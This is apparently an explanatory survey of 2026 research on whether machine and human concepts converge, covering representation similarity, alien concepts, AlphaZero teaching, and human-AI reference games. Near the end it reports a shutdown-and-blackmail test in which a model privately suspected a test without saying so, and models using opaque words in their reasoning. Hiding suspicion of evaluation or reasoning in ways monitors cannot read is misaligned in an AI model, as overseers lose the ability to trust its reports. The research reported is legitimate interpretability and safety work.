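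Huh and his colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models, which are networks trained on images, and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the neighbours were the same. The score is

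overlap = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours of item i. If the picture of a lighthouse and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, the overlap for that item is 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, got 0.135 for one pair of models on these items, so the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. That may not sound like much, but Huh and his colleagues found that language models that were better at language tended to have higher scores.

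They could also have compared every pair of items. A common measure for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is related to the correlation between two agents' ratings of animals. CKA is high when two networks represent the same pairs as alike. It had seemed to rise with capability too, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this was largely an effect of size.

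A network processes an item in a series of layers. Larger networks usually describe the item with more numbers at each layer, which raises CKA even between unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. With more pairs to choose from, the best match tends to be higher by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded almost all the shuffled ones.

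The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart items are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, a vision model and a language model might both place puffins next to penguins but differ in how much closer a penguin is to a puffin than to a whale.

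### How fine the agreement is

Even agreement about neighbours may partly reflect how few items there are to choose from. If two people each choose the ten animals most like a penguin from a list with only a dozen birds on it, their choices will nearly match. If the list includes every species of seabird, they may choose quite differently. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62.

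Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. With millions of pictures to choose from, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organize the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as the bat's world of echoes.

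To test whether captions just leave out too much, Koepke and colleagues used AI-written captions of up to 500 words for each picture. Longer captions improved the match at first, but it stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words and remained well below the match between two vision models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the argument. Neighbour overlap measures which items go together, whereas CKA depends on how alike they are. So when Gröger and colleagues compared the two measures, they changed both how much of the arrangement they looked at, from neighbours to the whole, and what they measured about it, from which items go together to how alike they are.

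To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. This is like the shortest road network that lets people drive between any two towns in a region. Connecting 1,024 towns this way takes 1,023 roads. The researchers built such a network for the items in each model and counted how many connections the two models had in common. This score also rose with capability after the correction for size.

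They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or road if its length differed between the models. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced the credit to about 39% of a full match. The neighbour score then fell to 39% of its original value and the road score to 35%. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell below 6%. A stricter requirement was bound to lower the scores, but it also made their rise with capability less clear. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both nearby and overall, but much less on how far apart those things are.

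In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but the reverse is not true, so the same pair can pass a test of neighbours and fail a test of distances.

Shi and colleagues also found weaknesses in the individual studies. The cheapest road network always includes the road from each town to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the roads that vision and language models had in common were of this kind, so the road score mostly repeats the neighbour score and is weaker evidence about the overall arrangement than You and colleagues suggest.

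The correction for size also has a problem. Some layers score much higher on CKA by chance than others, and the correction tends to subtract the highest chance score, even if the best real match was between other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of looking for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question. Their evidence is limited, since two of the families had only three model sizes each. In another family, preparing the networks' numbers differently reversed the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap, which is a reason to be cautious about all these results.

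Shi and colleagues agree with Koepke and colleagues about what happens with larger sets of items but interpret it differently. When they went from 256 pictures to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When they also increased the number of neighbours in proportion, the overlap stayed nearly level. They infer that the fall comes at least partly from testing the models at a finer scale. This is a fair point about the measure, but the models' mismatch on details is still real. Language models that differed only in their random starting settings matched about equally well at every scale, so a finer test doesn't have to produce a mismatch. Two networks that match only at a coarse scale may both have something like the category of cars but differ considerably in which cars they represent as alike.

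Koepke and colleagues had also reported that the match with vision models had stopped improving in newer language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on the captions. They compared 21 language models' scores on a test of general knowledge with how well the models matched a vision model. With the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, the correlation was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people for the purpose, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Models that scored better on a mathematics test didn't match the vision model significantly better, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with how things look.

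The trend Huh and his colleagues reported seems to continue in newer models, at least for knowledge of the world. But Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, so their result concerns the coarse scale. Even at that scale, the best overlap between vision and language models was a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

Networks might also use their representations in similar ways. For each word, one can calculate the change in a network's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated these changes for many words in a language model trained only on text. They used 1,446 words to fit a single rotation that would line these changes up with the corresponding ones in a model that can describe pictures, then tested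 it on other words. When they rotated the text model's change from "dog" to "elephant" and added it to the other model's processing of a photograph of a dog, that model reported an elephant.

The same method worked on vision models that had never received any text. This result is better evidence than a similarity score because the change taken from one network had the right effect on what the second network did. However, those models had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and labelled, so they had to learn distinctions that people make, such as the one between dogs and elephants.

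### Comparing models with people

Networks could develop representations that resemble each other's but not ours. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) points out that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis also predicts that as networks become more capable, their representations should become more like those in the human brain. Researchers have tested the resemblance to people more directly by giving models and people the same tasks.

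In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract words such as "art", which may make people think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. They repeated two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for such words, this time with 21 language models. They sorted the answers into categories, which in the first experiment were the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words.

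They then calculated how often each word led to answers in each category and measured the correlation between models and people across all the words. To score well, a model had to connect the same words with feelings as people do, and not just mention feelings equally often overall. They also repeated an experiment in which people rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to emotion or to colour. These were the results:

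| Task | Best model and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what comes to mind, 293 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing what comes to mind, 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on given scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, the models gave many more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings much less. Larger models were reliably better at rating, but not at listing. The models were also much more like one another than like people, despite coming from different companies. Someone who knew only how well the models agreed with each other might have concluded that they had found the natural way to think about abstract words.

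The gap is large, but the figures for people compare the averages of two groups, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. One person's lists would match the average less well, since individuals differ considerably even over concrete words. A fairer test of whether a model's concepts are more unusual than a person's would compare the model with individuals. Translation may explain part of the gap in the first experiment, where the original words were German and the models received English translations. It can't explain all of it, because the models did no better in the second experiment, which used other words and categories.

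The rating results suggest that the models encode roughly which words relate to feelings but don't mention this unless asked. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this inside Google's Gemma models. They identified patterns of activity connected with categories such as the social and the sensory, and strengthening one of these patterns made the model list more properties of that kind. So the models' conceptual networks may be closer to ours than their lists suggest. The models may differ from us most in which links they use in a given situation, as when NARS uses only some of the links it has stored for a term. Developers also train chatbots to answer in a certain style, which may affect what they list.

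*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) found another kind of mismatch. Students and language models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang such as "This food is gas", meaning it is very good. For each type of sentence, the correlation between the average ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 and from the students was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9.

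Bollepally and colleagues then measured the representational similarity between the models and the students. The match was generally poorer, particularly for idioms and slang. For sarcastic sentences, a small Llama model's pattern had almost no relation to the students' in one version of the experiment. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because the first averaged over all the sentences of a type, which hides disagreements about particular sentences, while the second compared the sentences one by one. The models were also far behind today's best, but size alone may not help much, since three Gemma models of different sizes had similar results.

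Evidence from brain recordings is more favourable. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), Hong, Shao and Feng recorded the magnetic fields produced by a speaker's brain during the telling of eight stories, then those produced by the brains of 22 listeners. Another 20 people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten scales, including space, time, emotion and animacy (how much a word has to do with living things). The researchers used these ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity would follow the speaker's, after allowing for the sounds of speech.

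The models' ratings helped with this prediction, as people's did, and larger models' ratings were closer to people's. The largest differences were in animacy, emotion and how social a word is, which agrees with the lack of feelings in the models' lists of properties. But the study doesn't show that the models work like brains, because it compared the brain recordings with the models' ratings, not their internal activity.

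Some of these gaps may come from learning only from text. Hong and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2025) as evidence that learning from images as well makes a model's concepts of objects more human-like. Images may not help with words like "justice", which are hard to show in a picture. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, an earlier study by Pezzelle and colleagues found that learning from images brought models closer to people on concrete words but made little difference to abstract ones.

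### Whether the agreement is discovered or inherited

Wentworth hypothesizes that learners would arrive at similar concepts because of how the world is. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up our concepts from it. If a model puts penguins near puffins, it may only be repeating what people have said about them. Vision models have the same problem to a lesser extent, even those that learn without labels or captions. People decided what to photograph, and they tend to take pictures of whole dogs and whole cars from about eye level.

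Two recent papers attribute convergence between networks to what they learn from. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) argues that models should partly converge if they learn the same relationships from similar data, but that nothing makes them place unrelated concepts in the same way. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses invented languages that share higher-level rules but differ in lower-level ones, much as two human languages might describe the same events with different words. On this account, networks trained on different languages become similar because of the structure the languages share.

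Neither explanation rules out Wentworth's. English and Chinese texts may share much of their structure because their writers live in the same world, in which case the models learn natural abstractions indirectly, from what people write. But the results would look much the same if the shared structure came from human bodies, interests and habits. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to study learners trained on data that people had not written, photographed or labelled.

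The network Ke and colleagues examined, which learned from a child's head-camera footage, comes somewhat closer to this. It had a unit for rugs though it was never given the word, but an untrained copy also had some units that matched concepts. The child also lived in a house full of things made for human purposes, so footage from a deep-sea robot would be a harder test.

Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about penguins has no reason to mind if it inherited its concept of them from people, because children get many of their concepts that way too. But a robot that learns to sort boxes by trial and error has no human text to inherit concepts from, so the agreement between language models and people is weak evidence that the robot's categories would resemble ours.

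Learning from human writing also doesn't guarantee that a machine's concepts will match human ones. The models in the study of abstract words had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they still mentioned feelings less often than people do. They also made similar choices to one another, so comparing two chatbots' associations with "justice" would be a poor way to check whether either had answered as a person would.

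## Whether people can learn concepts that machines have built

A system that learns from its own games or from raw measurements might build alien concepts, meaning concepts that no existing human word or phrase expresses. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that such concepts are possible and that people could still find ways to communicate with a system that has them.

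In their main example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining program everything they can find, including medical records, weather reports, crime figures, social media posts and traffic data. The program finds a pattern that seems to be the cause and points to instances of it in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure.

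The cause might be a disease that nobody had noticed. In that case we would only need a new name, because we already have the concept of a disease. But it might not fit "disease", "violence" or any other category we have, and then we would struggle even to say what sort of thing we were looking for.

The researchers would at least know that the program was sorting cases by whether they had the factor, so they might learn the category from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that draws maps and keeps redesigning them until the maps mix distance, time and politics, and their symbols no longer stand for one thing each. People might not know how to begin reading such a map.

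A system can also use an English word for an alien concept. If a credit-scoring program prints "Lucie is high risk", it may be applying a category of its own that only partly overlaps with what a banker means by "high risk".

### Whether anything could be untranslatable

Quine and Davidson considered how someone could interpret a completely unknown language. The interpreter watches the speakers and looks for translations that make them mostly sensible and mostly right about their surroundings. If they use the same word whenever it starts to rain, she tries translating it as "rain". Interpreting an unknown language is much harder than working out what Mrs Malaprop means on a particular occasion, because her hearers already know most of her words.

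Davidson held that if we couldn't translate what some creatures were doing, we would have no good reason to call it a language or to think it expressed thoughts. If he was right, nobody could have evidence of a language that we couldn't translate at all. A defender of his method might go further and say that we can always translate, so there are no alien concepts.

Cappelen and Dever answer that the method can fail to produce a translation even when a system is clearly doing something intelligent. We might see that it was sorting objects into categories but find that none of our own categories matched. They also point out that the method works by attributing beliefs and desires, or at least rational action, to whoever is being interpreted. A data-mining program may have nothing like a desire, so an interpreter might be unable to use the method on it.

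A follower of Davidson could accept much of this. In the example of the falling lifespans, we understand nearly everything about the program except one category. It may also be hard to tell a new category from a bad use of an old one. If the program groups some patients with birds and weather, it may have a concept that we lack, or it may be wrong about what spreads disease. The researchers could check whether the grouping still predicts deaths in other towns. If it did, they would have a reason to take it seriously before they understood it.

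The point about desires is less convincing for an AI agent that fixes software or books flights, because people can easily describe what it is trying to do. The point also raises the question of why we should think a system without beliefs or desires has concepts. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with a character, Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings in a different way, from the position of their quartz crystals.

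To rule out the rock, Cappelen and Dever ask whether the supposed meaning does what meanings do. They compare this to asking whether people who barter and have no banks could have a recession. Such people could have one if trade slowed, because a recession is a kind of economic slowdown, but not if they all just needed haircuts. The data-mining program does better than the rock on this test because its category separates some cases from others and people can use the results.

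### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with an alien concept. One is bridging, which means finding something in our own language that corresponds to the concept without matching it exactly. The other is integration, which means adopting the machine's concept as one of our own.

Some bridges between human and machine concepts rely on similarity, as when two people think of Aristotle in slightly different ways. Others cover only part of what the machine represents, just as a description of a painting leaves out things that only a picture can show. The correspondence can also be looser. "Ouch" expresses pain but doesn't state anything, so no statement translates it exactly. Still, someone who took every "ouch" to mean "I am in pain" would have no trouble understanding people who say it.

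The researchers could connect the program's category to a familiar concept by asking what the category is useful for. If it picks out places where deaths are about to rise, they could call these "danger areas" and send doctors there. This would stop working when a difference between the two concepts started to matter. For instance, people can leave a danger area, but the factor the program tracks might travel with them.

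Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that our idea of what concepts are for is based on human beings. Our concepts help us explain what people do, judge whether they are being reasonable and change what they believe. A system that did none of these things might still have concepts, but it would be harder to say which of ours matched them.

For integration, the researchers could coin a word such as "gloobish" and define it as "having the feature that makes the program's red light flash". This is easy but achieves little. You could likewise define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of Homer's *Iliad* mean in Greek, without knowing what they mean. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, as "elm" stood for elms when Putnam used it.

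It isn't obvious how people could learn concepts that machines have built. Putnam could defer to experts in his own linguistic community who knew more about trees than he did. Cappelen and Dever doubt that a program knows things in our sense, and they aren't sure that deferring to it would give our words its meanings. If causal contact is enough to pass on a meaning, we may only need to interact with the program for a while. If speakers must also share a convention of telling the truth and trusting each other, learning the program's meanings may be impossible, because it may be unable to take part in such a convention.

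Even if "gloobish" did refer to the feature, a doctor who used the word might not be able to recognise a new case when the red light was broken. She would share a reference with the program but know very little about how to apply the word. To use the concept herself, she would have to learn how the program sorts cases.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have tried to teach a machine's way of sorting cases in chess, where they can test whether a player has learned something. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. It has a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure that explores where those moves lead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*,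 looked for concepts inside the network that strong players might not have. Their method was roughly as follows:

1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they recorded the network's activity at every step of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, and at every step of a worse line that it had considered.
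3. They looked for a small set of units whose combined activity was higher throughout the preferred line, or lower if the plan was to avoid something.
4. They searched for other positions in which the same units distinguished the better line from the worse one. These served as examples of the concept.
5. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this student learned to choose the stronger version's moves.
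6. They discarded concepts that they could reconstruct from human games as well as from AlphaZero's.

In the third step, they gave each unit a weight vᵢ and made Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible while requiring that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity in the worse one. The dot means that you multiply each unit's activity by its weight and add up the results. Keeping the total of the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept involves as few units as possible. This method can find only concepts that take the form of a weighted sum, and AlphaZero may have others.

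The fifth step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the sixth removed 27.1% of the rest. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Still, the grandmasters received only concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so their results provide little evidence about how teachable AlphaZero's other concepts are.

The test for novelty also has a weakness because it compares AlphaZero's games with games people have played, and people don't play every idea they understand. A grandmaster might know a plan but avoid it because one slip would lose the game.

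Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

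| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too low. With such mixed results it has to be about 0.3 or more, so the gain is less certain than the reported figure suggests.

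In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square once Black attacks it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which justifies a detour that otherwise looks pointless. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

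The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four new ones later. But Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. They could only relate the concept to ideas players already have, such as gaining space on the board and recapturing pieces. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, that kind of explanation is a bridge, while the grandmaster was attempting something closer to integration by learning from examples.

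After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning AlphaZero's particular concepts. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas, but they can't rule it out. The chosen examples taught the weaker version of AlphaZero more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, but the researchers didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters. Every new puzzle also contained one of AlphaZero's ideas, so the test didn't show whether the players could tell when an idea wouldn't work.

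Solving new puzzles is still good evidence that the players learned to use something new, but not that they came to think about those positions as AlphaZero does. Like the program that learned kinship words, a grandmaster could give the right answers after eight puzzles while following a different rule. AlphaZero also connects each concept with a huge number of other patterns that nobody taught the players. This might not matter for winning games, since a player can find the right move for different reasons.

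*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence suggesting that strong chess networks move away from human ideas. The researchers examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This drop doesn't establish that the network has replaced human concepts with concepts of its own that people could be taught.

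### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no names for the concepts they had learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for the concepts machines use. Chess players use the words "fork" and "pin" because describing these tactics each time would take too long, and they would need similar words to discuss AlphaZero's ideas. People can also combine new words with old ones, as they did with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

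Hewitt and colleagues add that familiar words encourage researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment. A new word would remind people that the unit may respond to things nobody would call sentiment.

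A critic could object that we can describe any new concept by combining words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible for any machine concept, although the description might be long and awkward. If so, new words would be convenient but not necessary for understanding AI. But in Cappelen and Dever's example, not even a long description would match the program's category. The grandmasters' results are consistent with both views. Nobody has a good description of the concepts they learned, but that may only be because the concepts are complicated.

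Some expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen, because a machine that can do things no person can do will probably have concepts that no person has. Some evidence suggests that networks are easier to describe than researchers used to think. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who estimates that about 90% of the signals he examined from single units in one large language model have one main function. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some readers have made too much of it. Even if a unit has one main function, there may be no ordinary word for that function.

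Hewitt and colleagues have tried adding words to language models. A model represents each word as a row of numbers. To add a word, they create a new row and adjust only its numbers until the word has the intended effect. They made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another for the model's own concept of a good answer. People can put the second word in a request and see what kind of answer the model gives.

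In later work, described in Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers trained the new word on very short, single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma, a small model from Google, for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack", which seemed like a mistake because they had expected something like "concise". But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and told them to repeat. Asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce such a terse style.

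Hewitt calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, a description that works for the model but looks odd to people. The word also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, so the effect isn't limited to one network. But both models come from Google and may have learned from similar text.

Someone could use "lack" to get short answers without knowing why it works. They would know how to get a result from the machine but would not have learned its concept, as when "gloobish" is defined by the red light. A person might learn more from reading several of the answers than from the word.

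Models can also give longer explanations. When the researchers trained a new word on incorrect answers, Gemma said that such answers showed a complete lack of understanding of the question, and another time that they were "like a digital shrug". To check an explanation, the researchers put it into a request in place of the new word and see whether the model behaves the same way. This tests whether the explanation works on the model, so finding out whether it helps a person would take a separate test. The researchers also chose the answers they trained the words on, so a model that describes short or incorrect answers isn't revealing a concept that people lack. Hewitt adds that nobody knows under what conditions models can explain their new words.

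Models can also come to use words oddly when nobody has trained them on a new word. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found words such as "watchers", "marinade" and "overshadow" unusually often in the text that some models write while working out an answer. The models often used these words in several senses, and the researchers found them hard to interpret.

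### Turning a model's activity into text

Much of what a model does never appears in the text it writes, but researchers can try to translate its internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model for this. The first copy takes an activation, the list of numbers that records the model's internal state at one point, and describes it in English. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

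This gets around the problem that nobody knows beforehand what an activation stands for. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, its plain account of the method, explains that a description counts as good if the second copy can use it to rebuild the activation accurately. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or for making sense to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some mentioned things the model had apparently worked out about a user, such as their occupation.

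Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But The Decoder reports that the translations of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 sets of tests, the translations indicated such suspicions more than 5% of the time. In most of those ten, the model hardly ever mentioned them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings in other ways, such as changing the wording of the tests.

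These translations can also be wrong. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public demonstration of the method, warns that the output can be fabricated and calls for reliable tests that a model couldn't easily game. A related tool puts the concepts in a model's middle layers into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it mainly by leaving out groups of activations that gave poor results, but they also had to filter out words that didn't belong.

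On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. One of several reasons Lindsey (2026) gives in *Interpretability team priorities update* is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. People who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more problems with the model. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

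Anthropic's best-known results involve concepts that people already have. Everyone knows what it is to suspect a trick, so an English translation of that concept teaches them nothing new. A concept with no English equivalent would be a harder test. The first copy might approximate it with the nearest human words and leave something out. The second copy would then probably rebuild the activation less accurately, so researchers could at least tell that something was missing.

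The two copies might instead come to use ordinary words as a code, much as Gemma used "lack". The second copy could then rebuild the activation accurately from a description that misled every human reader. Researchers can check for this by rewording the description before the second copy reads it. If "terse" works as well as "lack", the reconstruction probably depends on the word's meaning. If only "lack" works, people still have to find out what the model means by it.

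## What differences in meaning do to work between people and AI systems

People can run into a difference in meaning without looking inside a model. Suppose the organiser of a children's science camp asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons. The organiser wanted less text and a few bold shapes that a child could take in from across a room. Both posters fit her words, so she can't point to a word the system got wrong.

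### Repairing a request for a poster

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) uses the poster request to introduce a framework for finding and repairing such mismatches. It calls each side's interpretation of the task a frame. A frame includes the attributes that someone considers, such as lettering, and the values, or settings, of those attributes, such as "rounded". A frame covers only what someone is using for the task, so it is closer to the "current meaning" of a term in NARS than to a whole conception. The table shows how two frames for the poster could differ and what the organiser could do about it.

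| Difference | On the poster | A move that could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The system considers colour and imagery but not the amount of text | Ask it to consider the amount of text too |
| Values | The system makes the lettering rounded, but the organiser wants it bold | Suggest bold lettering, or compare two versions |
| Relations | The system enlarges the letters without moving the lines apart | Say that line spacing should grow with letter size |
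| Constraints | The cartoons get the science wrong | Require the pictures to be accurate |
| Priorities | The system puts novelty first, but the organiser puts readability first | Say that readability matters more |
| Broader framing | The system treats the poster like a birthday invitation | Ask for something more like a children's museum display |

These moves change the frame directly. The organiser could also tell the system, for example, that the poster will hang in a school hallway, or ask it to imagine a five-year-old seeing the poster from the far end.

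A mismatch is easier to repair once both sides know where it lies. If the organiser says only "make it less childish", the system might tone down the colours when the problem was the amount of text, or spoil lettering that she liked. Both sides would learn more by comparing two versions that differ in one respect. The system could also help by listing the attributes it is considering, or by asking which of two interpretations she has in mind, as Rapaport's dinner guest did with "pudding". Subramonyam and colleagues think the two sides can stop once their remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

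Nobody has yet tested whether the framework helps. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from earlier theories, examples and more than 200 hours of discussion between two of them. They also used it to reinterpret problems that users had reported with three existing systems. One of these wrote quiz questions from textbook passages and had trouble identifying what to focus on. They suggest that it may have relied on how often names appeared, while teachers cared about causes and central claims. They acknowledge that this may not have been the real cause, and that they don't know whether their moves work better than rewriting the request. Displaying the system's frame could also mislead people, because the frame shown might not match whatever produced the poster, and the organiser could correct it and still get the same cartoons.

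### Reference games with AI partners

Other researchers have tested whether people and AI models can settle on meanings together, using games like the one in which students named tangram figures. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs described ten such figures to each other over 50 rounds, taking turns as director and matcher. The matcher couldn't reply, but after each round both partners learned which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had chosen. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and some were a person and GPT-5. Nobody told the people which kind of partner they had.

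Pairs of people chose the right figure 81% of the time in the first ten rounds and 93% in the last ten. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. The GPT-5 pairs nearly always described shapes and angles, and still used 56 words at the end.

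To test whether the mixed pairs had done badly just because of GPT-5's style, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told it to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and 59% of GPT-5's partners thought it was human. Accuracy rose a little but stayed well below that of human pairs, although copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two copies of one model do, but a person and a model may see different things in the same figure.

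Part of the difficulty may be that models have trouble recognising the figures. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) gave one human description at a time to six models that match text with images, and had them pick the matching figure from 12 tangrams. The best model was right 39% of the time, about half as often as people, and guessing would be right 8% of the time. These models are much simpler than GPT-5, so this is only weak evidence of why the mixed pairs struggled.

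AI pairs don't always improve, either. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 89 pairs match pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. The partners could chat freely by text, and the same partner directed in every round. The AI was GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning switched off so it would reply quickly.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over four rounds |
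|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest at the start, and did not improve |
| AI | Person | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
| AI | AI | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |

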